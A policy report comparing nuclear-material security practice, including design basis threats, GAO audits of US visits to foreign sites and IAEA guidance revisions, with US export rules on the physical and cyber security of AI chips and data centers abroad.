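The design basis threat describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator contribute to it, and it can include the attackers' numbers, weapons, vehicles, skills, knowledge of the site and help from insiders. Revision 5 recommends that states use a design basis threat for Category I material and for facilities where sabotage could have the most serious consequences. For less dangerous material, a general assessment of the threat may be enough.

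The likelihood of an attack is very difficult to estimate, so planners often assume that one will happen and ask whether it would succeed. The design basis threat also limits the operator's duty. A company can build a system to stop eight attackers with rifles and explosives, but it can't reasonably prepare for an army. The state accepts the remaining risk or deals with it through its own forces. A state should review the threat regularly, perhaps every year, and operators may have to redesign their protection afterward.

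The document is secret because it would show attackers how much force they would need. This secrecy makes it hard for a supplier to know whether a foreign site is secure. American officials could see the fences and count the guards without learning what threat the host country had designed them to meet.

An insider can bypass much of the system. The IAEA counts managers, contractors, inspectors and some visitors as insiders, and considers their access, authority and knowledge. An insider can choose the best moment and spread a theft over several weeks. Someone who took 50 grams of plutonium a day would have 2 kilograms after 40 working days, without setting off a fence alarm.

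The timeline calculation works poorly when an employee steals a little material at a time, because there is no continuous attack to interrupt. Operators instead rely on vetting, the two-person rule, locks on equipment even in areas that staff may enter, and exit searches. The accounting that states keep for safeguards can also expose the employee.

### Sabotage

According to the Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organization, the early recommendations concentrated on material that could help make weapons, and later versions gave more attention to attacks on facilities. The categories for theft are of little use for judging how dangerous an attack would be. Fresh highly enriched fuel can be in Category I, but it gives off little radiation, so blowing it up would contaminate very little. After use in a reactor, the same fuel is harder to steal but much more dangerous if dispersed.

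For sabotage, each state sets two thresholds for the release of radiation. Above the lower one, the consequences are "unacceptable" and the operator must protect the target against sabotage. Above the upper one, they are "high", and the operator should identify vital areas, which contain the material or equipment whose destruction could cause such a release. Vital areas get protection similar to that for inner areas. A vital area may hold no nuclear material, only equipment such as the pumps or power supplies that cool the reactor, because the fuel's own heat can cause the release if the cooling system is damaged.

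To apply the thresholds, the operator works out what would happen if sabotage succeeded, ignoring any security measures. As a shortcut, one example in the IAEA guide groups reactors by thermal power, with those above 100 megawatts in the top group and those of 2 megawatts or less in the bottom one. Almost any commercial power reactor therefore needs the strictest protection against sabotage, although its fresh fuel is only Category III.

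Attackers can use portable missiles or aircraft to strike from a distance without entering the site. The IAEA calls this a "stand-off attack" and lets each state decide which such attacks an operator must prepare for. Possible defenses include a wider perimeter, screens that block the view of the target, and stronger buildings. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers were stand-off attacks, and gate guards and a fence could not have stopped them.

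### Computer security and Revision 6

Revision 5 has very little on computer security. In *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, Lackner (2025) found only two paragraphs that mention cyber attack. They apply only to computers used for physical protection, nuclear safety and material accounting, which leaves out business systems and much of a plant's other equipment. The IAEA's 2018 guide goes further, covering attacks that falsify data as well as those that disable a system, and listing databases, access controls and alarm management as possible targets. An attacker who silenced an alarm through the network would leave the defenders less time to respond, as would one who got past the sensor in person.

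Revision 5 would therefore provide a good deal of guidance for a data center standard on fences, guards and vetting, but almost none on protecting the building's digital contents, which may be the most valuable thing there.

The IAEA is working on Revision 6. More than 100 people from over 60 countries took part in a preceding review, which concluded that only limited changes were necessary. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the work plan for the revision, lists computer security, insiders and emerging threats among the subjects to consider. It allows for drafting until February 2027, comments from member states from July to October that year, and publication in the second quarter of 2029, about 18 years after Revision 5.

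Some specialists want bigger changes, but Lackner prefers a modest revision because countries could adopt it sooner. Lackner argues for adding computer security throughout the text, since a separate chapter might look optional. Lackner also thinks the new text has to last at least ten years, so it should generally avoid naming particular technologies. This approach is sensible for rules about vaults, but similar rules for AI data centers would have to leave a lot to supplementary documents.

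### Prescribing measures or results

Some recommendations specify a measure, such as a permanently staffed alarm station, a barrier around the protected area or a 24-hour guard service. Others specify a result, such as guards and response forces that can "counter effectively" any attempted theft, or protection good enough to meet the threat that the state has identified. Revision 5 lets each country choose how far its own regulations follow either approach.

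Prescribed measures are easy to apply and check. An inspector can see whether the alarm station is staffed, and the state doesn't have to share its secret threat assessment with the operator. This approach suits Category III material in a country with a low threat. But the same list may be excessive at one site and inadequate at another. The approach also shifts responsibility to the state, because an operator who has installed everything on the list has complied, even if attackers could still reach the material before the guards do.

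Under a performance-based rule, the operator must show that the whole system works. In the vault example, the operator could remove the barrier that takes 2 minutes to defeat if the response force could arrive in 7 minutes instead of 10. The attackers would then need 10 minutes, and the margin would grow from 2 minutes to 3. A prescriptive rule that required three barriers would forbid this change, even though it would make the site safer.

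Most of the burden is in checking that the measures work, because the operator and the regulator both need expertise, and the operator must be able to protect secret information about the threat. They have to test sensors, time how long it takes to break through barriers, and simulate attacks. For Category I material, Revision 5 recommends performance tests at least once a year, including exercises such as force-on-force drills, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat the guards. Computer models can cover many more scenarios, but the IAEA warns that they may miss practical problems that an exercise would reveal.

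Many countries combine the two approaches. They may use performance standards for the most dangerous material and fixed rules for the rest, or supplement a performance standard with compulsory rules on matters such as vetting. Lackner reports that many regulators, especially in countries with advanced nuclear programs, say their countries follow the spirit of Revision 5 but not word for word.

That flexibility makes it harder for a foreign government to judge whether protection is "equivalent" to Revision 5, as cooperation agreements require. A visitor can check off a list of measures in a day or two. If the country has chosen different measures, the visitor has to examine response times, test results and the threat the site was built to defeat, and the host may be unwilling to share all of this with foreigners.

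## Who checks that partner countries keep the promise, and what have the checks found?

The partner country's own nuclear regulator does most of the checking. The United States also sends teams to sites that hold US-obligated material, which is material that it supplied or that a partner produced with American fuel or reactors, but only if the partner agrees. The teams found that security met the IAEA's guidelines on about half of their visits between 1994 and 2010, and at roughly seven in ten of the sites they assessed between 2009 and 2015. Those figures exclude sites that no team visited, and some sites with large amounts of highly enriched uranium went more than 20 years without a visit.

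Most of the public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Why IAEA inspectors don't check the guards

IAEA inspectors enter many of the same buildings, but only to verify nuclear material accounts for safeguards. Their work probably helps security a little, because a country that must account for its plutonium to outsiders should notice a theft sooner.

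IAEA inspections give Washington little information about American material, however. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the inspectors do not track which supplier's conditions apply to the material they count. The IAEA also keeps each country's inventory confidential, even from other member states, unless the parties have agreed to share it. American officials therefore can't learn from the IAEA how much US-obligated plutonium a particular plant holds.

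GAO read all 27 cooperation agreements in force in 2011 and found none that gave the United States a specific right to verify physical protection at a site. Most let the two governments review the adequacy of protection and consult about it, as the agreement with the United Arab Emirates does. Three agreements from before 1978 did not contain the security guaranty. The closest thing to a right of access was a side document to the 2008 agreement with India that provides for consultation visits at two spent-fuel reprocessing plants.

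### How a US team gets in

Physical protection visits began in 1974. The Department of Energy usually leads them through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and the teams include officials from the State Department and the NRC and experts from the national laboratories. A slide in NNSA's 2012 presentation *International Nuclear Security Program* lists more than 170 visits in 48 countries, but the speaker's notes for that slide give 130.

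The agencies choose which countries to visit mainly by the type, quantity and form of the material there. Countries with Category I amounts of American highly enriched uranium or plutonium come first. In 1987 the NRC recommended revisiting each of these countries at least every five years, and the agencies adopted that as a goal. A poor result on an earlier visit or an expected change in a country's stock can also prompt a visit.

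The United States has its best opportunity to ask for access while an export license is pending, because a government waiting for fuel has a strong reason to agree. GAO identified two cases since 2000 in which a US team visited a site after the country applied for American highly enriched uranium. In another case, a team visited a site to assess whether it could protect much more plutonium than it already had.

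The team first discusses the country's laws and regulations with its government. It then visits the site and compares the protection there with the recommendations in INFCIRC/225. NNSA told GAO that the test is whether a site meets the "intent" of the recommendations. At the end, the team briefs the host government, which decides whether the site's operator may attend.

GAO's auditors went to four facilities and heard mixed opinions of these visits. Representatives of one site described a recent visit as a "tour" and said the team had left no written observations. NNSA objected to that description, saying that the country's officials had heard the team's findings in person and that NNSA now routinely hands over its briefing slides. Officials in another country said they had learned "quite a lot" and hoped the discussions would continue.

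### What follows a poor result

A poor result carries no automatic penalty. The team recommends improvements, and the United States then relies on persuasion, money and any license application the country has pending.

Persuasion sometimes leads host countries to improve security. At one site with Category I material, a team recommended perimeter fences, sensors between the fences, video cameras to assess alarms, and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later saw an armed guard outside the building, workers putting up a 12-foot fence around it, and another fence with motion detectors under construction around the whole research complex. The host did not let the auditors into the building.

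In the early 2000s, a team found many problems at another country's research reactor, and the site supervisor rejected its assessment. The supervisor argued that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the IAEA's guidelines were open to interpretation. Both arguments had some basis in the guidelines.

The Department of Energy can pay for better security in countries that aren't wealthy, but it expects high-income countries to pay for their own. It can also take the material away, so the country no longer has to guard it. By 2011, one of its programs had brought back more than 1,240 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium from 23 countries and Taiwan, and had improved security at reactors in ten partner countries.

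All of this depends on the partner country's consent. One country refused American security upgrades at a research reactor for nine years, and the problem was resolved only when all the highly enriched uranium had left the country. Two others would not accept help until the United States had settled other nuclear questions with them. As of 2011, the United States had never used its right under the agreements to demand the return of material.

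### The 2011 audit

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked GAO to examine how well the agencies tracked American nuclear material abroad and assessed its security. GAO collected the available records of visits since 1974 and compared the sites visited with a government database of nuclear exports. It also interviewed American, foreign and IAEA officials. The public report summarizes a classified one, so it doesn't name most of the countries concerned.

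GAO analyzed the results of the 55 visits from 1994 through 2010. The teams found that security met the IAEA's guidelines on 27 visits and did not on 21. For the other seven, the team could not assess the site or the agencies had lost or never filed the paperwork. Excluding those seven, the pass rate is 27 out of 48, or 56 percent.

That rate describes the teams' visits, not all sites with American material. The teams gave priority to dangerous material and to places with earlier problems, and repeat visits to a weak site could lower the pass rate. But sites that refused a visit are missing from the figures and may have had worse security. The IAEA also revised its guidelines in 1999, so the teams did not apply the same test throughout the period. The audit still shows that failures were common, including at sites the agencies considered important.

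US teams also took five years or longer to revisit the site in 13 of the 21 failures. In three other cases, the United States removed the vulnerable material within five years, which made a return visit less important. The agencies had met their goal of visiting every five years for only two countries with Category I material, and GAO estimated that they had missed it for 21. GAO also identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of highly enriched uranium but that no US team had visited.

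The agencies had trouble planning visits partly because they did not know exactly where the material was. In 1992 Congress ordered the NRC to report within 90 days on the location and use of all the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported. Working with other agencies, the NRC verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still overseas, or less than 7 percent.

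The remaining 16,340 kilograms were not necessarily missing. American estimates matched the partner's figure in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight cases the partner did not reply in time. But the agencies never issued another report to explain the differences, and by 2011 they still had no complete inventory.

An annual inventory reconciliation, in which two governments compare their records of nuclear material and correct the differences, would have helped. The United States did this with only five partners, and only one of those exchanges covered individual facilities. The annual report for Japan ran to 69 pages, while the one for Euratom, the European atomic energy community, covered 27 countries in a single page. Australia, a large uranium exporter, reconciled its records with every partner and reported the results to its parliament each year.

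Department of Energy officials told GAO that the best measure of the visits' success was that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium disappeared. The site of that theft still fell well short of the IAEA's guidelines in 1990.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because serious attempts are rare. If 30 poorly guarded sites each faced a serious attempt once in 1,000 years on average, we would expect about one attempt over 35 years (30 × 35 ÷ 1,000), and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of none. GAO added that reported thefts are a poor measure when the United States has an incomplete record of its material. That point is weaker, because the host country and the IAEA keep their own accounts and would probably notice the loss of enough material for a bomb.

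### The agencies' objections

The Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department disagreed with most of GAO's recommendations. The sharpest dispute was over GAO's call for the State Department to seek a right of access in new and renewed agreements. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring such a right if the department did not seek it.

The State Department answered that partners had let American teams into every site the teams had asked to visit. It also warned that countries see security as a matter of sovereignty and could buy from a supplier with easier terms. The concern about losing sales is partly justified, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines leave security to the recipient government.

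The Department of Energy and the NRC pointed out that the agreements generally bind both sides to the same terms, so a partner could demand to inspect American sites that hold its material. This is a problem because the United States treats details of where it keeps highly enriched uranium and plutonium as sensitive or classified. The Department of Energy also feared that some countries would give up on an agreement, which could leave their material less secure.

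GAO accepted the point about reciprocity and added a caution to its recommendations, but it did not change its position on access. Partners had agreed to visits whenever the agencies asked, but this did not reassure GAO, because many sites believed to hold Category I material had gone years without a visit or had never had one. GAO also noted that the licensing review and the partner's written assurances come at the time of a shipment, while an agreement often lasts 30 years or more.

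The agencies argued that IAEA safeguards already tracked the material and that a new inventory system would be expensive. The NRC said that precise figures mattered for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium but much less for plutonium still inside spent fuel. This largely matched GAO's position, since its main concern was weapon-usable material. GAO noted that neither agency had analyzed the cost, but GAO had not analyzed it either.

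The NRC also complained that GAO was criticizing agencies for not doing things the law neither required nor authorized. GAO agreed that the law did not require them, which was why it had suggested that Congress consider changing it.

### What changed after 2011

The agencies eventually carried out four of the seven recommendations, according to GAO. They adopted a formal method for choosing which sites to visit, reviewed their own performance, and went to sites they had neglected. The Department of Energy finished an inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in June 2013, 21 years after Congress first asked for one. It showed that more than 13,000 kilograms remained overseas.

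The agencies did not carry out the other three recommendations. They did not create a central database of material abroad or arrange for partners to report weapon-usable material facility by facility. In 2015 the State Department said it had not sought access rights because it did not believe partners would accept them. GAO found no such rights in the agreements that had come into force since its audit, and as of September 2016 Congress had not acted either.

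GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reviewed President Obama's 2009 initiative to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The report gave a second count of the visits' results.

| | 2011 audit | 2015 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1994 through 2010 | April 2009 to March 2015 |
| What GAO counted | 55 visits | 43 sites, judged at the initial visit |
| Met the guidelines | 27 | 32 |
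| Did not meet them | 21 | 13 |
| Result unknown | 7 | None reported |

The figures for 2015 add up to 45 sites instead of 43, so the pass rate was somewhere between 71 and 74 percent. Six of the 13 failures were at Category I sites. GAO described the results as an improvement, and they probably were, but the two counts aren't strictly comparable because their periods overlap and one is of visits while the other is of sites. The United States was also removing material from vulnerable places during those years, which would raise the pass rate even if no guard force got better.

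In the roughly five years up to 2015, US teams visited all seven countries that GAO identified as holding Category I amounts of American highly enriched uranium. But a visit to a country does not always cover all its sites, and GAO found four Category I and seven Category II sites that no US team had visited in at least 20 years. These sites held 3,588 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, including 2,261 kilograms that had never been in a reactor and was therefore easier to steal.

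The Department of Energy said that some governments had delayed or denied access because of difficult political circumstances. This weakened the State Department's earlier argument that existing agreements provided enough access. GAO replied that it wasn't clear the department had asked to visit all 11 sites.

The department accepted GAO's recommendation to visit such sites, but said it was already doing so. In October 2015, the trade publication *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* reported that a US team planned to visit one of the Category I sites within six months (Tabirian 2015). GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented. Its explanation relies on work that the agencies completed by September 2014, a year before the audit came out, so it doesn't show that anyone has since visited the 11 sites.

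GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) examined 23 American programs that help protect nuclear material abroad. Officials and outside experts told GAO that some facilities still had inadequate physical protection and that advances in cyber capabilities could increase the danger. In some of the countries with security risks, poor relations with the United States limited what the programs could do.

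In 2023, GAO made three recommendations about coordination within the US government, none of which dealt with the right to enter a foreign site. It asked NNSA and the Defense Department to clarify who does what in countries where both work, and the National Security Council to include guidance for agencies in its planned strategy. All three bodies did so that year.

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $61 million for the program that led the visits in 2012, compared with $86 million in 2026. The department says that is enough for its priority work because some of the 2026 money will pay for projects in 2027, including security support for new cooperation agreements.

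### Advisory missions, review conferences and rankings

Governments can also invite the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends experts from several countries to compare a state's security system with IAEA guidance and suggest improvements. By December 2010, IPPAS had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries. The United States received its second mission in 2024, according to remarks by NNSA administrator Jill Hruby (2024).

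A government may find it easier to accept criticism from an international team than from its fuel supplier, and the United States is in a better position to recommend these missions when it hosts them too. But a country with something to hide doesn't have to invite one. The host government receives the mission's report and decides whether anyone else may read it, so a supplier may learn only that the mission took place.

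The Convention provides even less information about individual sites, because it requires parties to report only their laws to the IAEA. The parties held the first review conference under the 2005 Amendment in Vienna in 2022. They concluded that the text remained adequate but did not grade one another's compliance.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, scores countries in its Nuclear Security Index on matters such as their regulations, treaty commitments and political stability. The 2023 edition found that security conditions were getting worse in countries with weapons-usable material, the first such finding since the index began in 2012. The index relies mostly on public information and involves no facility inspections, so it is more useful for identifying countries with weak laws than for finding weak sites. A country with excellent regulations and a badly guarded laboratory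 could still score well.

### Access, inventory and repeat visits

American experience in Russia shows how much checking security depends on access. From the early 1990s, the United States paid for better security at dozens of Russian nuclear sites. It did so as assistance, not under a supplier's agreement, since most of the material was Russia's own. In December 2014, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia cut back the cooperation. American specialists had finished work on only three of the 11 buildings on their list at the time, and Russia made no promises about when or how it would finish the other eight. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that little is now known about security at the sites, including whether Russia has maintained the equipment the United States paid for.

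A written right of entry would make a refusal a breach of the agreement, and the supplier could respond by withholding new exports, though this would not have forced Russia to allow entry. The best time to negotiate such a right is before the first delivery, while the buyer still needs something from the supplier. The supplier would probably have to grant a similar right in return or explain why it should not, and the same would apply to an agreement on data centers.

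The long effort to locate American uranium abroad is a reason to list material by site from the start. Export records showed what had left the United States, but not what reactors had since used up or what had moved to another building. The Department of Energy has had a similar problem with plutonium. In 2017 it told GAO that it had begun to reconcile its records of American plutonium abroad and that the work would take years.

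Even a good inventory and a right of entry would achieve little without repeat visits, because guards leave and alarms break after a team has gone. The agencies say they also learn about repairs from embassy staff and from laboratory experts working with the host country, so they still get some information during a five-year gap between formal visits. But the Department of Energy told GAO that no American law set how often teams should visit or revisit a site, and that its own targets were not requirements. An agreement could set a deadline for repairs after a failed assessment and require another visit to confirm them.

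## What security rules apply today to American AI chips and models hosted abroad?

No US rule sets a security standard for every foreign data center that holds American AI chips. The rules in force mainly control which companies may receive the chips and who may use them. The government came closest to a general standard in January 2025, when it issued a rule that included a list of duties for data center operators, called Supplement No. 10. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of it, including the export classification for model weights.

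These rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of AI chips. Its authority continues after a chip leaves the United States, so a later sale to another country or transfer to a new user in the same country may also need a license. American chips remain subject to legal obligations abroad, as US-obligated nuclear material does, but the chip obligations fall on the companies that hold or sell the chips, while the nuclear obligation falls on the host government.

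### From the 2024 program to the November 2026 rule

BIS normally reviews exports of advanced chips license by license. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing program for "validated end users" to data centers. BIS approves these operators in advance, so American exporters can ship to them without a license for each order. The customs and trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Export License Exception Expanded* that operators had to meet the program's requirements up front, including high standards of physical and cyber security. Operators joined voluntarily in return for faster delivery.

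The AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025 was much broader. It extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. It also created a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. An item's ECCN determines which license rules apply to it. Data center operators could still become validated end users, but they now had to meet the detailed conditions in Supplement No. 10.

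Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the new administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Kharon, a trade-risk research company, BIS argued that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Chip companies and some partner governments had also protested.

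For the next 18 months the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations while BIS declined to apply it, and companies were unsure which older requirements still held. In May 2026 BIS clarified that one older requirement still applied, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Advanced chips needed a license, wherever the buyer was, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule as a whole.

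BIS formalized the rescission in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is binding, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may change it. Because of an executive order on terminology, the rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean what earlier rules called "artificial intelligence".

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed, so model weights no longer have their own export classification. The change makes little practical difference because BIS had never enforced the control.

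It is less clear whether the November rule removes Supplement No. 10, which was still in the regulations in late August 2026. The November rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes", which on a plain reading would include the supplement, since BIS published it as part of the Diffusion Rule. The November rule also amends part 748 of the regulations, where the supplement appears. But BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, and its summary of the November rule does not mention Supplement No. 10. Even if the text remains, its model-weight provisions apply to models "specified in ECCN 4E091", a classification that no longer exists. The October 2024 program came from a separate rule, so the rescission does not by itself end it.

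### What Supplement No. 10 required

Whatever its legal status, BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* is the most detailed security standard the United States has written for AI data centers abroad. Some of its 19 paragraphs deal with ownership, customers and Chinese suppliers, and others limit how much of its computing power an operator could place abroad. The security duties begin with the fourteenth paragraph.

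The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its requirements on FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the program that the US government uses to approve cloud services for its own agencies. FedRAMP relies on NIST 800-53, a catalog of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS added nine specific measures from the catalog. One requires guards at the entrances around the clock. Another requires penetration tests of the building's physical controls, which are less demanding than the mock attacks at nuclear sites. A third requires a security operations center to watch for and respond to incidents. Operators also had to put model weights in the highest federal category for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

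BIS made these security standards binding by incorporating them by reference, as nuclear agreements do with INFCIRC/225. It even required compliance with "all best practices" in a National Security Agency cybersecurity information sheet, which had been only advice. But experts from many countries drafted INFCIRC/225, while every security standard that BIS adopted here is American. A foreign company that wants chips may not mind, but a foreign government might find it harder to promise, in a treaty or agreement, that its data centers will follow documents that the United States can rewrite alone.

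The supplement also had rules for the building itself:

- no windows in the areas that hold the servers;
- compliance with three sections of the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms that hold classified intelligence;
- either a roving guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter intrusion detection system "with a 15-minute response time".

In the last rule, BIS did not define "response", which could mean one guard who arrives to look or a force able to stop an armed group. BIS also did not say how long the barriers behind the sensors should hold. In the earlier example of a vault with 12 minutes of barriers, a force that took 15 minutes would arrive 3 minutes late even if the fence alarm worked perfectly.

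The supplement required operators to analyze threats, vulnerabilities, probabilities and consequences themselves, whereas in nuclear practice the state writes the design basis threat. A data center company lacks a state's intelligence on attackers and has a financial reason to assume they are weak. The supplement also applied the same physical requirements to every data center of a validated end user, with no equivalent of the nuclear Categories I to III. A site running last year's models would have needed the same protection as one holding the weights of a developer's best unreleased model.

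The rules on staff were more specific. The operator had to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the building or its systems, and run a program to detect insider threats. It had to check anyone who could enter without an escort against US sanctions lists. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies from those places. An operator can make these checks, but it usually cannot find out whether the local security service suspects an applicant, which is one reason nuclear guidance makes the state responsible for vetting policy.

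The rules for chips in transit were closer to nuclear practice. The operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a shipment plan that included vetted carriers, an unbroken record of custody, anti-tampering measures and an inventory on arrival. The operator had 30 days to report a theft, loss or sign of tampering to BIS, a long time given that missing chips can cross several borders in a week. The rules also covered wiping and disposing of old chips.

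Other paragraphs covered software and networks, and included limits on where operators could store the most advanced weights and how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to those weights.

### Counting, auditing and the role of governments

Supplement No. 10 had stronger record-keeping rules than the nuclear system. Every February 1 and August 1, an operator had to give BIS a count of its advanced chips for each facility, including any it had lost, broken, moved or sold. The United States has never obtained routine reports of this kind on nuclear material from most of its partners. Chips are also easier to account for in one respect, because each remains a single object with a serial number.

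Each year an outside assessor had to attest that the data center met the NIST requirements. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. The operator also had to report its own failures, keep records for five years and cooperate when BIS audited its records and facilities.

On paper, this is more access than the United States had under any of the 27 cooperation agreements in force when GAO reviewed them. But BIS could enforce this right only against the company. Its officials still need the host country's permission to inspect a site there, which a company can't grant. If the host refused, BIS could penalize the operator, though the operator might have done nothing wrong.

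Similarly, Supplement No. 10 required operators to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". A company can prepare to disable chips or alert Washington, but it can't stop its own government from taking over a building. Only a promise from the host government directly addresses that risk.

BIS did leave room for arrangements between governments. The supplement divided validated end users into "universal" and "national" ones. Universal status let companies from the United States and a short list of close partners build in many countries. National status covered one country, and a company from outside the partner list could get it only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the companies that relied on it could lose their status, and universal validated end users could lose the ability to operate in that country.

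This is the closest that American chip rules have come to a section 123 agreement. But BIS did not specify what the arrangement had to contain or ask for a guaranty of physical security, so a brief statement of cooperation might have been enough.

An operator that broke the rules could lose its validated status, in one country or worldwide, be refused further chips or licenses, and face any other penalty US law allowed. The threat to future supply would have been serious for a company that planned to keep expanding. But no operator ever had to meet the security paragraphs. BIS set a deadline of January 15, 2026 for those on baseline security, cybersecurity and staff, and it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule well before then. There is therefore no record of compliance, costs or failed inspections to compare with the record from the nuclear visits.

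### The remote access rule of November 2026

The November rule deals with remote access, a different danger from theft. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them over the internet from a data center in another country. An inventory would not have detected this, because the chips never moved. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

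Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask questions. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

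The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports a January 2025 White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is equivalent to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the 12 million TPP threshold is about 760 chips. For chips with a TPP of 21,000, it is about 570, and the number will keep falling as chips improve. A customer could cross the threshold by renting less than 1 percent of the chips in one of the largest AI data centers.

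BIS counts "linked" data centers together if a network lets them share work as a single system. Two linked sites that each rented out 400 of the 15,800-TPP chips to Chinese companies would provide about 12.6 million TPP and need a license. Without the link, each would provide 6.3 million, well below the limit. This leaves a customer some room to spread its rentals among unconnected providers, although training one large model across them would be much harder.

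The rule still applies after delivery. If a data center later starts serving such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Sellers and data centers must also investigate who owns their customers.

The same rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions and worse treatment under export rules.

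These rules are closer to the nuclear promise of peaceful use than to physical protection. They limit what a data center may do with its chips but don't cover its guards or fences, so an operator could comply fully and still have its most valuable model stolen.

### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates now has the most favorable terms of any Gulf country. Under a rule that BIS (2026) issued in July, certain recipients there can receive advanced chips without a license. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), these recipients are Emirati government agencies (including the armed forces), local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies, and two Emirati AI companies. The two AI companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it or they "become US companies", a phrase that BIS did not define.

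The exemption covers only companies named on a list, so an exporter has to check that the recipient and every end user are on it. Other Emirati companies can ask to be added, and BIS will consider their record and their ability to comply with export rules. Listed companies are still subject to the end-use controls in part 744 of the regulations, which include the new remote access control. A listed Emirati company that rented 1,000 advanced chips to a Chinese developer would therefore still need a license.

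BIS justified the rule partly by the United Arab Emirates' commitments to protect sensitive American technology from diversion or misuse, and linked it to the two governments' May 2025 partnership on AI. The partnership includes plans for a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt. A commitment to protect technology "from diversion or misuse" is far more general than Article 8 of the Emirates' nuclear agreement, which defines a level of protection and provides remedies. The nuclear agreement shows that the two governments can agree on detailed security terms when American law requires them.

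Individual approvals carry more specific duties. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Morgan Lewis reports that certain Emirati companies have built compliance programs to meet the physical security, cybersecurity and diversion requirements of earlier American authorizations. It expects those programs to shape what the US government requires of other companies in the region, and the July rule to be the template for other Gulf countries.

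That may produce good security at those sites, since each company wants its next shipment. But a standard that grows out of separate approvals is hard for anyone outside the negotiations to evaluate, and the next administration can change it as easily as this one dropped Supplement No. 10.

### Individual licenses, sales to China and the Chip Security Act

BIS can attach security conditions to any license, and the license holder must pass them on to the other parties they affect. Federal law generally keeps license application details confidential, so the public tends to learn about conditions when BIS writes them into a rule or a company discloses them.

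For example, a January 2026 rule moved sales of certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS 2026). The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The law firm Pillsbury lists several conditions. An independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States, and no company from an embargoed country may control the laboratory. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must meet requirements for the physical security of the chips and for screening customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

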